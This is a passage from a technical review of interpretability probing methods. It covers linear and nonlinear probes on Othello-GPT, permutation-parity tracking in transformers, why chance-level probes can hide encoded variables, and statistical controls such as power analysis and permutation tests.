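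The first hint of a different explanation came from single neurons. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes a neuron in layer 5 that seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 during odd moves, and to the opposite colours during even moves. Black plays the odd moves, so in both cases the disc on D1 belongs to the opponent and the disc on E2 to the player about to move.

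Nanda then fitted separate linear probes to odd and even moves, and both were almost perfect. A probe fitted to one set of moves also worked reasonably well on the other once he swapped its predictions for the two colours.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move. They used the model that Li and colleagues had trained. Their accuracies, in per cent, were as follows:

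| Stream | Linear, black/white/empty | Nonlinear, black/white/empty | Linear, mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| x⁰ | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| x¹ | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| x² | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| x³ | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| x⁴ | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| x⁵ | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| x⁶ | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| x⁷ | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

The three probes probably don't start at the same depth. x⁰ seems to be the embedding for the two probes with black-and-white labels, but it can't be for the mine-and-yours probe, which gets the three-way label right 90.9% of the time at x⁰. A probe that does this must also tell empty from occupied squares at least that often, and the paper reports only 76.8% for that distinction at the embedding. The mine-and-yours column most likely starts after layer 1. The contrast between 75% and 99% doesn't depend on where the columns start.

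To see why the first labels failed, suppose the stream holds two numbers along separate directions. One, s, is 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The other, m, is 1 if the disc on a given square belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent.

| Player to move | Owner of the disc | s | m | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | 1 | 1 | Black |
| Black | Opponent | 1 | −1 | White |
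| White | Player to move | −1 | 1 | White |
| White | Opponent | −1 | −1 | Black |

The colour is the exclusive or of the other two variables, s and m. If the four cases are equally common, s and m each average zero over the black discs and also over the white discs. The two class means are then equal, so a linear probe fitted in the usual way cannot use s or m to predict the colour. If the data include only black's turns, m averages 1 for black discs and −1 for white discs, and the probe succeeds.

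The information that the relabelling uncovered was therefore already available to the first probes. Black and white follow from m and s together, and s is easy to read. Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, trained a similar model and found that linear probes identified the player to move with over 99% accuracy. Turn order doesn't exactly match odd and even moves, because a player without a legal move has to pass, but passes are rare.

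Nanda's split by turn is useful even when the researcher doesn't know the right labels. If a probe fails on pooled data, the researcher can fit a separate probe for each value of another variable that might reverse the code. If each probe is accurate within its own group but gives reversed answers on the other, this suggests an exclusive or. Nanda suspected that the original nonlinear probe had computed this exclusive or itself, which is one reason a nonlinear probe's success needs its own controls.

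### What an accuracy of 75% can hide

The black-and-white linear probes looked weak, with an accuracy of 75%, but still did much better than always answering "empty". That answer is right 47% of the time, since about 30 of the 64 squares are empty on average. The probes' accuracy therefore seemed high enough to reflect some knowledge of colour.

But suppose that a probe separates empty from occupied squares perfectly and tosses a coin for the colour of each disc. With 47.05% of squares empty, its accuracy is

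0.4705 + 0.5 × 0.5295 = 0.735

Li and colleagues measured an error of almost exactly 26.5% with linear probes after the first layer of the untrained network. This makes sense because a square outside the centre is occupied if and only if its token has appeared. With random weights, attention probably spreads fairly evenly over the earlier tokens, so the stream holds a rough average of them. A linear probe can detect a token in that average.

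A probe can also gain a little accuracy from information about whose turn it is, without reading the colour of any particular disc. A move that flips k discs improves the mover's balance by 1 + 2k, so the opponent's lead before the move and the mover's lead after it add up to 1 + 2k. Every move flips at least one disc, so this sum is at least 3, and the player who has just moved leads by at least 1.5 discs on average, ignoring passes. Labelling every disc with that player's colour therefore gets at least 0.75 more discs right on average than tossing a coin. This is 1.2% of the board and raises the accuracy to about 74.7%.

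The linear probes in the 2023 comparison scored between 74.4% and 75.0% after the embedding. They may well have decoded only which squares were occupied and whose turn it was. If a probe makes no mistakes on empty squares, an overall accuracy of 75.0% corresponds to about 53% on occupied squares. Reporting accuracy on occupied squares separately would have made the null result on colour obvious.

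The original linear probes did somewhat better, reaching 79.6% at best, or about 61% on occupied squares. It is unclear why the two studies differ by almost five points. Part of the gap could come from the original study's random split, which would have put positions from the same game in both the training and test data.

Even 79.6% is no evidence that the probe tracked the flips. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared the probes with a predictor that knows whether each square has been played, by whom and how long ago, but never works out which discs change colour. This predictor scored 80%, including 64% on occupied squares. Garg then expressed each probe's score as a share of the gap above that floor:

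(probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

The ceiling is 1 because the moves determine the board. With black-and-white labels, Garg's linear probe had an accuracy of 74% and a share of −0.30 of the gap between floor and ceiling, and a nonlinear probe had 89% and 0.45. With mine-and-theirs labels, the floor was 81%, and a linear probe had an accuracy of 99% and a share of 0.92. The two linear probes differ much more in share than in raw accuracy.

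The floor depends on which summaries of the input the researcher allows. If these are only the move number and the square's position, the floor drops to 62%, and the same black-and-white linear probe recovers a third of the gap. Both floors are valid, but the lower one tests whether the residual stream holds anything beyond the stage of the game, while the higher one tests whether it reflects the flips.

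Baldwin's replication reports another high probe score that should be compared with a baseline well above chance. He trained a model on games in which each player preferred moves near one of four corners. Linear probes identified the preferred corner with up to 99% accuracy, where chance is 25%. Probes on a model trained only on unbiased games still reached 93%, because the board position alone largely reveals the corner.

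An unexpectedly low baseline can also mislead. Nanda and colleagues report accuracies of only 34% to 37% for linear probes on an untrained network, whereas Li and colleagues' error rates imply 71% to 73%. Always answering "empty" would score 47%, and a properly fitted probe shouldn't do worse, so the lower figures probably reflect a failed fit or a different way of averaging. Using them as the baseline would greatly overstate how much training improves probe accuracy.

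### Editing the board

Both studies also edited the board represented in the stream to test whether the predicted moves changed to match. Li and colleagues used gradient descent to adjust the stream at the last position until the output of their nonlinear probe changed to a different colour for one square. They repeated this in every layer from a chosen one onwards, then compared the model's top N predictions with the N moves that would be legal on the edited board. The average number of wrong or missing moves fell from 2.68 without an edit to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

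Such a powerful method could change the model's behavior in ways that have little to do with how it normally works. Nanda and colleagues replaced it with a single addition per layer. To turn an opponent's disc into one's own, they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square, scaled by a constant. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing discs by adding the "empty" direction reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. Unlike those of the most accurate belief probe for Mess3, these probes' directions affect the model's output.

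The model's predictions also depend on its variable for whose turn it is. In one example, Baldwin reversed this variable after layer 1, and the model's probabilities shifted to nearly the right moves for the other player, plus two illegal ones. The probes showed that later layers rebuilt the board from the other player's point of view, with some mistakes. This is the expected result if the model uses the turn to work out who owns each disc.

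An edit sometimes affects squares it wasn't meant to change. In another example, Baldwin changed the disc on A1, but the probes showed the disc on B2 changing too, and the model gave a legal move too little probability. The probe directions for the two squares overlap. This may be because the network itself mixes these squares, or because the probe learned that neighbouring squares often have the same owner.

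### The shape of a layer profile

A variable can be readable at the embedding, become readable in a single jump, or become gradually more readable over several layers. In Othello, whether a square is empty or occupied becomes readable in a jump. The probe's accuracy is 76.8% at the embedding, presumably because the move number shows how full the board is, and rises to 98.9% after the first attention sublayer, before any MLP.

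The weights show how this happens. Nanda and colleagues passed each move's embedding through the value and output matrices of the first-layer heads and compared the result with the probe's "empty" direction for that move's square. For the best-matching head, the cosine similarity averaged −0.862 over the 60 playable squares. So the heads copy each move to later positions in a form that lowers the probe's "empty" score for its square. Some of these heads attend only to the current player's own moves and others only to the opponent's.

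Ownership becomes readable more gradually, from 90.9% to 99.6% in the mine-and-yours column. A natural explanation is that each layer computes more of the flips. F1 for whether a disc flipped on the latest move supports this, as it also rises over the layers, from 75% to 97%. But the profile averages over all squares and positions, so it would also rise gradually if each square became perfectly readable in a single layer and that layer differed between squares. Separate curves for discs that have flipped zero, one or several times would help distinguish these cases.

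A forum post from 2026 describes all three shapes in small transformers. In models trained on routes through cities, most of the readable information about location was already in the embedding table. In a model trained on Bach, the way one note leads to the next became readable in the first layer. In the post's Othello model, the board became gradually more readable up to layer 4. The author registered two predictions before training, but they concerned mazes and web-server logs rather than these profiles, and both failed.

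In the city example, training can place neighbouring streets close together in the embedding table, so a probe on the trained network beats one on an untrained network even if no layer computes anything about location. The untrained baseline therefore can't show what the layers add. To test that, the researcher has to compare the layers with the trained embedding.

The layer where a probe is most accurate is also not necessarily the one where an edit works best. In Baldwin's model, probe accuracy peaked after layer 6. But when he overwrote the whole stream with a vector calculated from a different board, the predictions fitted the new board best if he did this after layer 4 or 5. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the model seems to develop and use its board representation about halfway through. The board can stay readable after that, even though the model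 has already used it.

Nanda and colleagues recorded the first layer at which the probes got all 64 squares right, and the first at which the model's output layer gave only legal moves. From around move 30, the legal moves increasingly came first, reversing the order seen earlier in the game. The model may have a shortcut for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. It still uses the board representation late in the game, since edits to it in the second half reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

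### Disputes and refinements

Even when a probe can read the board, the model may treat two move sequences that lead to the same board differently. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) summarises the main challenge, by Vafa and colleagues. A model trained on championship games accepted a move after one opening but rejected the same move after another opening that led to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. The model trained on random games didn't have this problem, so the finding limits what one can infer from accurate probes more than it contradicts the results above.

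Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, offer an explanation for a related weakness involving different boards with the same legal next moves. They separated squares that affect the next legal moves from squares that don't. Linear probes read the second group less well in every layer, and the gap grew with depth.

They then retrained the model with the same random seed and data order and divided each weight update into three parts. The direct part comes from predicting the next move with the current position's stream. The pre-cached part comes from later predictions that attend to this position. The shared part comes from predictions that don't use this stream but train the same weights. They measured how far each part moved the stream towards its final value along the probe's direction.

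For squares that don't affect the next move, the direct part had no clear effect, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7 to 2.7. The intervals for the pre-cached part (0.6 to 3.1) and the shared part (2.9 to 9.9) were both above zero. The model therefore learns these squares mainly because they matter at other positions. Averaging over all 64 squares hides this difference, as it hid the difference between occupancy and colour.

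The 192 linear directions, one for each combination of square and state, may also share a structure. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, fitted a probe that learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state. The probe maps the stream to a matrix B and scores each combination as rᵀBf. With 52 dimensions for the squares and two for the states, it reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% of the linear probes' parameters, and edits based on the probe worked almost perfectly.

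The directions recovered from a version with 64 dimensions for the squares matched the ordinary linear probes almost exactly. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because 64 dimensions are enough to reproduce any set of linear probes for 64 squares. The success with 52 dimensions shows that the squares share some structure, though reducing 64 dimensions to 52 is modest compression.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tests whether the stream holds a second linear copy of the board. The researchers fitted a probe after layer 5, removed its directions for each square and fitted a new probe. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which they take as evidence that there is only one copy. But 33% is well below the 47% that a probe would get by always answering "empty", and a probe should do better still using the move number alone. If 33% is an average over the three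 classes, it is chance level and supports the conclusion. If it is ordinary accuracy, the second probe probably failed to train, and the result is only weak evidence against a second copy.

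## Permutation parity: at chance although the full state is readable

A linear probe can sometimes read a network's full state but not a simpler property that the state determines. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to keep track of shuffled objects. In some of these models, a linear probe could read the final arrangement of the objects, but no linear probe at any layer could read whether that arrangement was even or odd.

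The researchers used models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, mostly Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model already trained to predict ordinary text. The input is a sequence of 100 permutations, of three objects in one task and five in the other. At each position, the model has to output the running product, the arrangement that all the permutations so far produce together. For each task, the researchers generated a million sequences, trained on 90% of them and kept the rest for analysis.

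### Composing two permutations

A permutation can be written as a list of destinations. For example, 213 moves the first object to place 2 and the second to place 1, and leaves the third where it is. Applying 213 and then 231 gives the following:

| Object | Place after 213 | Place after 231 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 3 |
| Second | 1 | 2 |
| Third | 3 | 1 |

The running product is 321. In the opposite order, the same two permutations give 132, so the order matters.

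A permutation is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps to produce, and even otherwise. For example, 213 takes one swap and is odd, while 231 takes two and is even. Their products in the two orders, 321 and 132, are both odd. In general, the running product is odd exactly when the sequence so far contains an odd number of odd permutations. A model can therefore find the parity by counting the odd permutations, without using their order.

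Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, prove that for three or more inputs, a model that ignores their order, as counting does, can always recover the parity of the product but no finer information about it.

### Predicted curves for rival algorithms

Li and colleagues predicted what a probe for the running product would find under several algorithms. If the model multiplies in one permutation per layer, then for a sequence of T permutations, only the first l running products are ready after layer l, a fraction l/T of the total.

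A faster method is to group permutations in pairs. With four permutations a, b, c and d, layer 1 computes ab at the second position and cd at the fourth, and layer 2 joins them into abcd at the fourth. The stretch that each position covers doubles with every layer, so the readable share is 2^l/T until it reaches 100%. For T = 100, the two methods give these shares:

| Layer | One permutation per layer | Pairwise grouping |
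|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 3 | 3% | 8% |
| 5 | 5% | 32% |
| 6 | 6% | 64% |
| 7 | 7% | 100% |
| 12 | 12% | 100% |

A fully parallel method would make every running product readable after a fixed number of layers, regardless of sequence length. Li and colleagues describe such a method for three objects, but it doesn't extend to five. A fully parallel method can be hard to distinguish from pairwise grouping at a single sequence length, but with 200 permutations, pairwise grouping would need an eighth layer while the parallel method would need no extra layers.

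The probe's accuracy should be higher than these shares, because three objects have six arrangements, so a random guess is right for one in six of the products that aren't ready. Under pairwise grouping, the expected accuracy at layer 3 is therefore 8% + 92%/6, or about 23%. Knowing the product of the last eight permutations doesn't improve a guess about the product of a longer sequence, because random earlier permutations make all six results equally likely.

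The last candidate finds the parity first, within a fixed number of layers, and uses pairwise grouping for the rest. Once the parity is known, only three arrangements remain possible, which raises the expected accuracy at layer 3 to 8% + 92%/3, or about 39%. A separate probe for parity should reach 100% accuracy from an early layer on. Under plain pairwise grouping, the parity probe could improve along with the state probe or stay at 50%, depending on how the model encodes the state.

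### Two families of models

In all the trained models, the accuracy of the state probe rose roughly exponentially with depth, and the state became readable at deeper layers for longer sequences. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step or fully parallel computation. The step-by-step method was already unlikely, because it would give only the first 12 answers in a 12-layer model, and the models were accurate up to about the length of their training sequences.

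The models fell into two families when probed for parity. In the parity-first models, a linear probe could read the parity from early or middle layers on. Around layer 2, the state probe gave the correct arrangement of three objects a probability of about one third, as expected if the probe could read only the parity. In the pairwise models whose curves the paper shows, no layer encoded the parity linearly, though in some other pairwise models only the last layer did.

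Models that differed only in the order of their training data could end up in different families. GPT-2 models split about evenly. Pythia models tended to become pairwise if they had been pretrained on text and parity-first if they started from random weights. Training a model to predict parity before the main task made it parity-first. The pairwise models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences.

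The attention heads support this division. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gave odd permutations significantly more attention than even ones. The three highest scores in each type of model were as follows:

| Task | Parity-first models | Pairwise models |
|---|---|---|
| Three objects | 90.1%, 86.4%, 67.1% | 3.3%, 3.0%, 2.0% |
| Five objects | 83.6%, 80.6%, 50.3% | 5.9%, 3.8%, 3.2% |

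A head that attends to odd permutations doesn't necessarily count them, because it outputs a weighted average, and the average of three identical vectors is the same as the average of four. The output can depend on the count if the head also attends to one fixed token. With equal weights, that token gets 1/(k + 1) of the attention when there are k odd permutations, and an MLP could convert this into odd or even. But when k is large, consecutive counts give nearly the same value, such as 1/50 and 1/51. This may be why some of the heads covered only part of the sequence, such as the middle or the end, since each part contains fewer odd permutations than the whole.

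It is unclear how far these mechanisms extend to ordinary language. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* examined models given descriptions of several changes to a situation. The models retrieved and combined the relevant information at the last token, once the question was clear, rather than building up the state across tokens or layers.

### Six states on a hexagon

The parity probe fails in the early layers of the pairwise models because, for a long sequence, the last position holds only the product of the most recent permutations, whose parity gives no information about the parity of the whole. The failure in the last layer is harder to explain. The model's output layer reads the state there, and the state determines the parity, so the information must be present.

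A simple picture shows how this can happen. It is an illustration and not the geometry that Li and colleagues measured. Arrange the six states in a ring so that each differs from the next by a swap of two neighbouring digits, and place them at the corners of a hexagon:

| State | Parity | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 | Even | 1 | 0 |
| 213 | Odd | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 231 | Even | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| 321 | Odd | −1 | 0 |
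| 312 | Even | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| 132 | Odd | 0.5 | −0.87 |

A state probe only needs to find the nearest corner. The squared distance from an activation h to a corner c is ‖h‖² − 2c·h + ‖c‖². The first term is the same for every corner, so the nearest corner is the one with the highest value of 2c·h − ‖c‖². These scores are linear in h, so a softmax probe can learn them and would identify all six states perfectly.

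For the parity probe, x and y both average zero over the even states and over the odd states. If the six states are equally common, neither coordinate covaries with parity, so least squares gives both a weight of zero and predicts 0.5 everywhere. Logistic regression does the same, because the gradient of its loss at zero weights is proportional to the difference between the class means, which is zero. Since the loss is convex, no other weights can do better.

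A probe can still classify four of the six states correctly, for example by separating 123 from the other five with a line and calling 123 even and the rest odd. No line can do better. Any line cuts the ring into two runs of neighbouring states. Parity alternates along each run, so correct answers can outnumber wrong ones by at most one per run, which allows at most four right and two wrong in total.

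In a finite sample, the class means differ slightly by chance, so the fitted weights are tiny instead of zero. The line they define is almost arbitrary and could classify two, three or four of the six states correctly. Its loss would still be close to that of a constant guess, so loss is a more reliable measure than accuracy here.

### What the measured geometry looks like

In the parity-first models for three objects, the states formed a triangular prism, with the three even states in one plane and the three odd states in a parallel plane. The class means differ by the distance between the planes, so a linear probe can easily read parity.

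Li and colleagues plotted the activations of two of the pairwise models along three directions. The even and odd states were mixed together in the first model, but a plane separated them in the second, a GPT-2 model. The three directions covered only 41.8% of the variance in the first model, so the plot alone can't rule out a parity direction outside those three. The probes are better evidence because they used the whole activation.

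For those linear probes to fail completely, the states must be arranged in a special way, with the averages of the three even states adding up to the same vector as those of the three odd states. Six points can differ along up to five independent directions, and the residual stream of Pythia-160M has 768 dimensions. If the averages of the six states did span five directions, some linear function could take any chosen value at each of them, including 0 for even and 1 for odd.

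At least one natural code has this property. The permutations of three objects correspond to the symmetries of an equilateral triangle, and each symmetry has a 2 × 2 matrix. The even permutations are rotations by 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and the odd ones are reflections. Each of the four matrix entries averages zero over the rotations and over the reflections, so a linear probe on the entries can't read the parity. The parity is the determinant, ad − bc, which depends on products of entries.

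A network that composes permutations by multiplying such matrices would produce this null result. This is speculative for the pairwise models, since any other balanced arrangement would fit the probe results equally well. But Zhang and Li found rotation-based codes in recurrent networks that track even permutations of five objects.

### Exclusive or and the general theorem

If all states are equally common and the classes have the same size, the smallest possible example has four states. One such example is the exclusive or of two bits. Linear regression can't predict it at all, because both classes have their mean at (0.5, 0.5), though the best line gets three of the four values right. A four-way probe can identify each pair of bits.

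The usual explanation of this example is that no line separates the two classes, an observation that *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem* (2026) credits to Minsky and Papert. Equal class means are a stricter condition than inseparability. Suppose the points 0 and 3 on a number line belong to class A and the point 1 belongs to class B. No threshold separates the classes, but their means are 1.5 and 1, so a fitted linear probe does slightly better than a constant prediction.

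*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations, proves the general result for any number of classes. The class means are all equal if and only if no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant under any convex loss.

The first half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. Under a convex loss, the average loss within a class is at least the loss of the class's average prediction. For a linear predictor, that average prediction is its prediction at the class mean. If all classes have the same mean, this prediction is the same for every class, so a constant predictor does at least as well.

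For the other half, suppose that a constant is optimal under logistic loss, and let p be the share of cases with y = 1. The best constant predicts p. The gradient with respect to the weights at that point is

E[(p − y)h] = p(E[h] − E[h | y = 1])

If the constant is optimal, this gradient must be zero, so the mean activations for y = 1 and y = 0 both equal the overall mean.

The theorem concerns convex losses, and accuracy isn't one, so the line that gets four of six states right doesn't contradict it. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, make a similar point about AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On the hexagon, ranking states by x puts the even state above the odd one in five of the nine even-odd pairs. But a fully fitted logistic probe gives every state the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5 on the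 data used to fit it.

### What a chance-level linear probe establishes

If a well-fitted linear probe scores at chance, the class means are equal or nearly equal at that layer and position, on that distribution of inputs. The variable may still be present. In the pairwise models it certainly is, because you can look up the parity of the state probe's top answer. If the state probe is right 95% of the time, that parity is right at least 95% of the time.

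This procedure succeeds because choosing the highest of six scores is a nonlinear step. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives a similar example with one cluster in each quadrant of a plane. A two-way linear classifier can't predict the variable, but a four-way one can identify the quadrant, and the quadrant determines the variable. An MLP in a later layer could also recover the parity.

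Information can remain linearly readable within subgroups even when the overall class means are equal, as with disc colours in Othello. For example, He and colleagues used the method from *LEACE* to equalise the mean embeddings of chest X-rays from patients with and without a chest tube. They could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

A linear probe can also recover part of the information about a variable and miss the rest. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) considers storing only the difference between two independent features, each of which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The best linear readout of the first feature has an R² of 0.5 for every p. A readout that sets negative values to zero is wrong only when both features are 1, and at p = 0.05 its R² is about 0.95. Similarly, in research that Lee and colleagues review, a nonlinear probe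 recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

The model's own answers can help us interpret a null result. Zhang and Li trained four-layer transformers on the 12 even permutations of four objects, which fall into three classes of four. At positions 17 to 100, one model chose the correct class 99.96% of the time but the exact permutation only 24.98% of the time. Linear probes could read the class but stayed near chance at identifying the permutation within it.

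Zhang and Li point out that these probes don't rule out a nonlinear code. But the model's output probabilities were also almost uniform within each class, as expected if it hadn't computed the exact permutation. By contrast, the pairwise models of Li and colleagues give answers with the correct parity, so the parity probe can only fail because of how they encode parity.

### When patching shows that the parity is fixed

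To find out when the models determine the parity, Li and colleagues used pairs of sequences that differ only in the first permutation. They patched activations from the run on the original sequence into the run on the altered one, in one layer and at all positions up to some point. They then measured how far the final answer moved back towards the original one.

Under pairwise grouping, the number of positions that must be replaced to restore the answer should double with each layer. In a sequence of eight permutations, the path from the first permutation to the final answer runs through position 2 after layer 1, position 4 after layer 2 and position 8 after layer 3. Replacing only the first two positions restores the answer after layer 1 but not after layer 2, because position 4 already contains the effect of the altered permutation.

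The researchers separated pairs whose final states have the same parity from those whose final states have opposite parity. In the pairwise models, both kinds of pair showed this doubling pattern, so the models didn't compute the parity earlier than the rest of the state. The probes alone couldn't have shown this, because a model could compute the parity early and store it in a form that no linear probe can read.

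In the parity-first models, only pairs with the same parity showed the doubling pattern. For pairs with opposite parity, replacing the earlier positions restored the correct parity only up to about layers 3 to 5. After that, the final position already held the parity of the altered sequence. For a few more layers, the replacement could still restore other aspects of the state, and the model then gave answers with the wrong parity. This shows that the parity-first models use parity as a separate component, which a successful linear probe can't establish.

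The state probes suggested that parity was available around layer 2, somewhat earlier than the patching results suggested. The two measurements may come from different training runs. Or parity may have been readable at the final position by layer 2 while that position continued to take in information from earlier ones, so that patching could still change the parity. Patching whole activations can't identify which directions carry the parity. To test whether the prism's parity axis does, researchers would have to swap only the component along that axis and check whether the answer moves to the matching state in the other plane.

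## Testing a chance-level result with more data and nonlinear probes

In an interpretability puzzle from 2026, solvers had to find the one variable that a small text classifier doesn't encode linearly. A pretrained encoder turns a short text into 384 numbers, and a five-layer MLP uses them to predict eight yes-or-no variables, such as whether the text mentions a food, a colour or a country, with more than 95% accuracy on each. One solver fitted linear and nonlinear probes to the 64 activations after the second layer. For seven variables, both probes had an AUROC of at least 0.995. For country, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.487 and the nonlinear probe 0.987.

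All the information the MLP later uses to recognise a country has to pass through those 64 activations, so it was certain to be there and the solver only had to find how it was encoded.

The solver first checked whether country was a logical combination of two other variables, such as their exclusive or. None of 63 combinations matched it more than 51.2% of the time. The length of the activation vector was more useful. Texts that mention a country tend to have shorter vectors, so ranking texts by length gave an AUROC of 0.21, or 0.79 with the ranking reversed.

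A logistic regression that also used squares and products of the activations' eight main directions reached 0.973. One direction did most of the work, and it had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the linear probe's direction for food. Squaring the position along the food direction was enough to predict country with an AUROC of 0.976. A simplified version looks like this:

| Food | Country | Position on the food axis | Square |
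|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | −3 | 9 |
| No | Yes | −1 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 3 | 9 |

The sign of the position z gives food, and its square gives country. The four combinations were about equally common in the data, so the average position is zero with or without a country. The class means were also equal for permutation parity. The next layer can still recover country, because two hidden units, max(0, z) and max(0, −z), add up to |z|, the distance from zero.

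The solver also trained a network to hide country from a linear classifier that was learning to read it. AUROC ended at 0.519 for a linear probe and 0.974 for a nonlinear one, while the network still recognised countries with 94.9% accuracy.

### How much a score near 50% rules out

With a chance level of 50% and 1,000 test examples, the standard error of a probe's accuracy is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1000), or 1.6 percentage points. To beat chance in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the probe has to score about 52.6%. A probe whose true accuracy is 52% would reach that score only about 35% of the time. Raising that to 80%, the usual target for statistical power, takes about 3,900 test examples. The same power takes about 620 examples if the true accuracy is 55%, and about 15,500 if it is 51%.

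Testing many heads produces false positives. If none of a model's 64 heads carries the variable, about three will pass the 52.6% threshold, and the best will score about 53.7% on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which raises the threshold to about 55%. A head with a true accuracy of 52% would then pass only 3% of the time. It is often better to choose the most promising head on one set of prompts and test it alone on a fresh set.

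Accuracy is also a poor measure when one class is rare. Suppose a variable is positive in 10% of cases, and one activation has a mean of 1 for positive cases and 0 for negative ones, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The best possible probe is 90.1% accurate and always answering "no" is 90% accurate, but the probe's AUROC is 0.76, well above the chance level of 0.5. More generally, *Better-than-chance classification for signal detection* finds that tests based on accuracy are less likely than other tests to detect a difference between two distributions. It examines several possible causes, including the coarseness of accuracy and badly chosen regularisation.

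A large test set doesn't help a probe that had too few training examples. Suppose two equally common classes differ by one standard deviation along one direction of a 512-dimensional stream, with equal noise in every direction. The best possible accuracy is 69%. A simple linear probe that assigns each activation to the nearer estimated class mean would average about 56% after training on 200 examples and 68% after training on 20,000.

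*On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes using a pilot study to choose the size of the training set. The method takes half the difference between two probes' scores as a margin, then uses a statistical bound to find how many examples would keep a fitted probe within that margin of the best one. The recommended sizes gave a power above 0.8 in the paper's case studies. However, the calculation miscounts the possible probes. For 4,096 dimensions and a margin of five points, it gives 40,000 examples because it counts 2³² × 4,097 probes. But 4,097 weights with 2³² possible values each allow (2³²)^4097 probes, for which the same formula requires about 73 million examples, far more than probes need in practice. A more useful check is to refit the probe on growing subsets of the data and see whether its held-out score is still rising.

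Strong regularisation can also make a probe miss a variable. As the belief probes for Mess3 showed, a ridge penalty shrinks the weights on low-variance directions the most, so the probe can almost entirely miss a variable that the network encodes faintly. The best penalty may differ between layers and variables, so researchers should use validation data to choose it separately for each layer and variable.

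### Permutation tests and scores below chance

A single shuffled-label control gives one example of what chance can produce. A permutation test repeats the shuffle many times and compares the real score with the whole range. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, use such a test to assess whether a classifier has found real class structure. If k of m shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

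p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

With 100 shuffles, as in *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, the p-value can't fall below 1/101. A Bonferroni correction for 64 heads at the 0.05 level would need at least 1,279 shuffles. Alternatively, researchers can apply each shuffle to all 64 heads and record the best score. Comparing the best unshuffled score with these shuffled ones corrects for the number of heads and accounts for any overlap in the information they carry.

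*Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) explains that shuffling only the test labels shows whether one particular classifier beats chance. Refitting the probe after each shuffle shows whether the procedure can learn any classifier that beats chance, which is the more relevant question for a null result.

Small datasets can produce misleadingly high or low scores. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* cites experiments in which classifiers reached 70% on two-class labels that carried no information. Scores far below 50% usually come from a dependence between the training and test data. Suppose a researcher has five positive and five negative examples, and tests a probe on each one after training it on the other nine. The held-out example's class is always in the minority among those nine, so a probe that predicts the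 majority class gets every example wrong.

A random split can cause a milder version of this problem. If a dataset has five true and five false statements about India, and the training set gets all five true ones and three false ones, both test statements are false. A probe that has learned to associate India with truth will get both wrong. A blog post, *classification based hypothesis testing* (2016), shows the same effect with 12 points per class. In one split, the class means are reversed in the held-out points, and the classifier gets only one of eight right.

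Below-chance scores can also reveal structure. *An Analysis of the Anti-Learning Phenomenon for the Class Symmetric Polyhedron* describes datasets on which most learning algorithms fit the training data well but do systematically worse than chance on the test data. For example, a linear regression fitted to the exclusive or of the bit pairs 00, 01 and 10, with values 0, 1 and 1, predicts 2 for the pair 11, whose true value is 0. The regression misclassifies whichever pair is left out of training. A score well below chance may therefore point to a nonlinear code if the split keeps whole combinations of inputs out of the training set.

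### Why a nonlinear probe needs a control

If a null result remains after these checks, it makes sense to try a nonlinear probe next, since an MLP in a later layer might use the variable in a form that no linear probe can read. Lee and colleagues list several known nonlinear codes. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers in addition problems along a spiral, and one recurrent network encodes token position in concentric shells.

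However, a nonlinear probe may succeed by doing the computation itself, as Nanda suspected of the first nonlinear probes for Othello. To check for this, one can train the same kind of probe on a similar variable that the task never requires. If the task requires the exclusive or of two bits, a and b, the comparison could be the exclusive or of a and a third bit, c. If the probe reads both equally well, its success is weak evidence of what the network computed.

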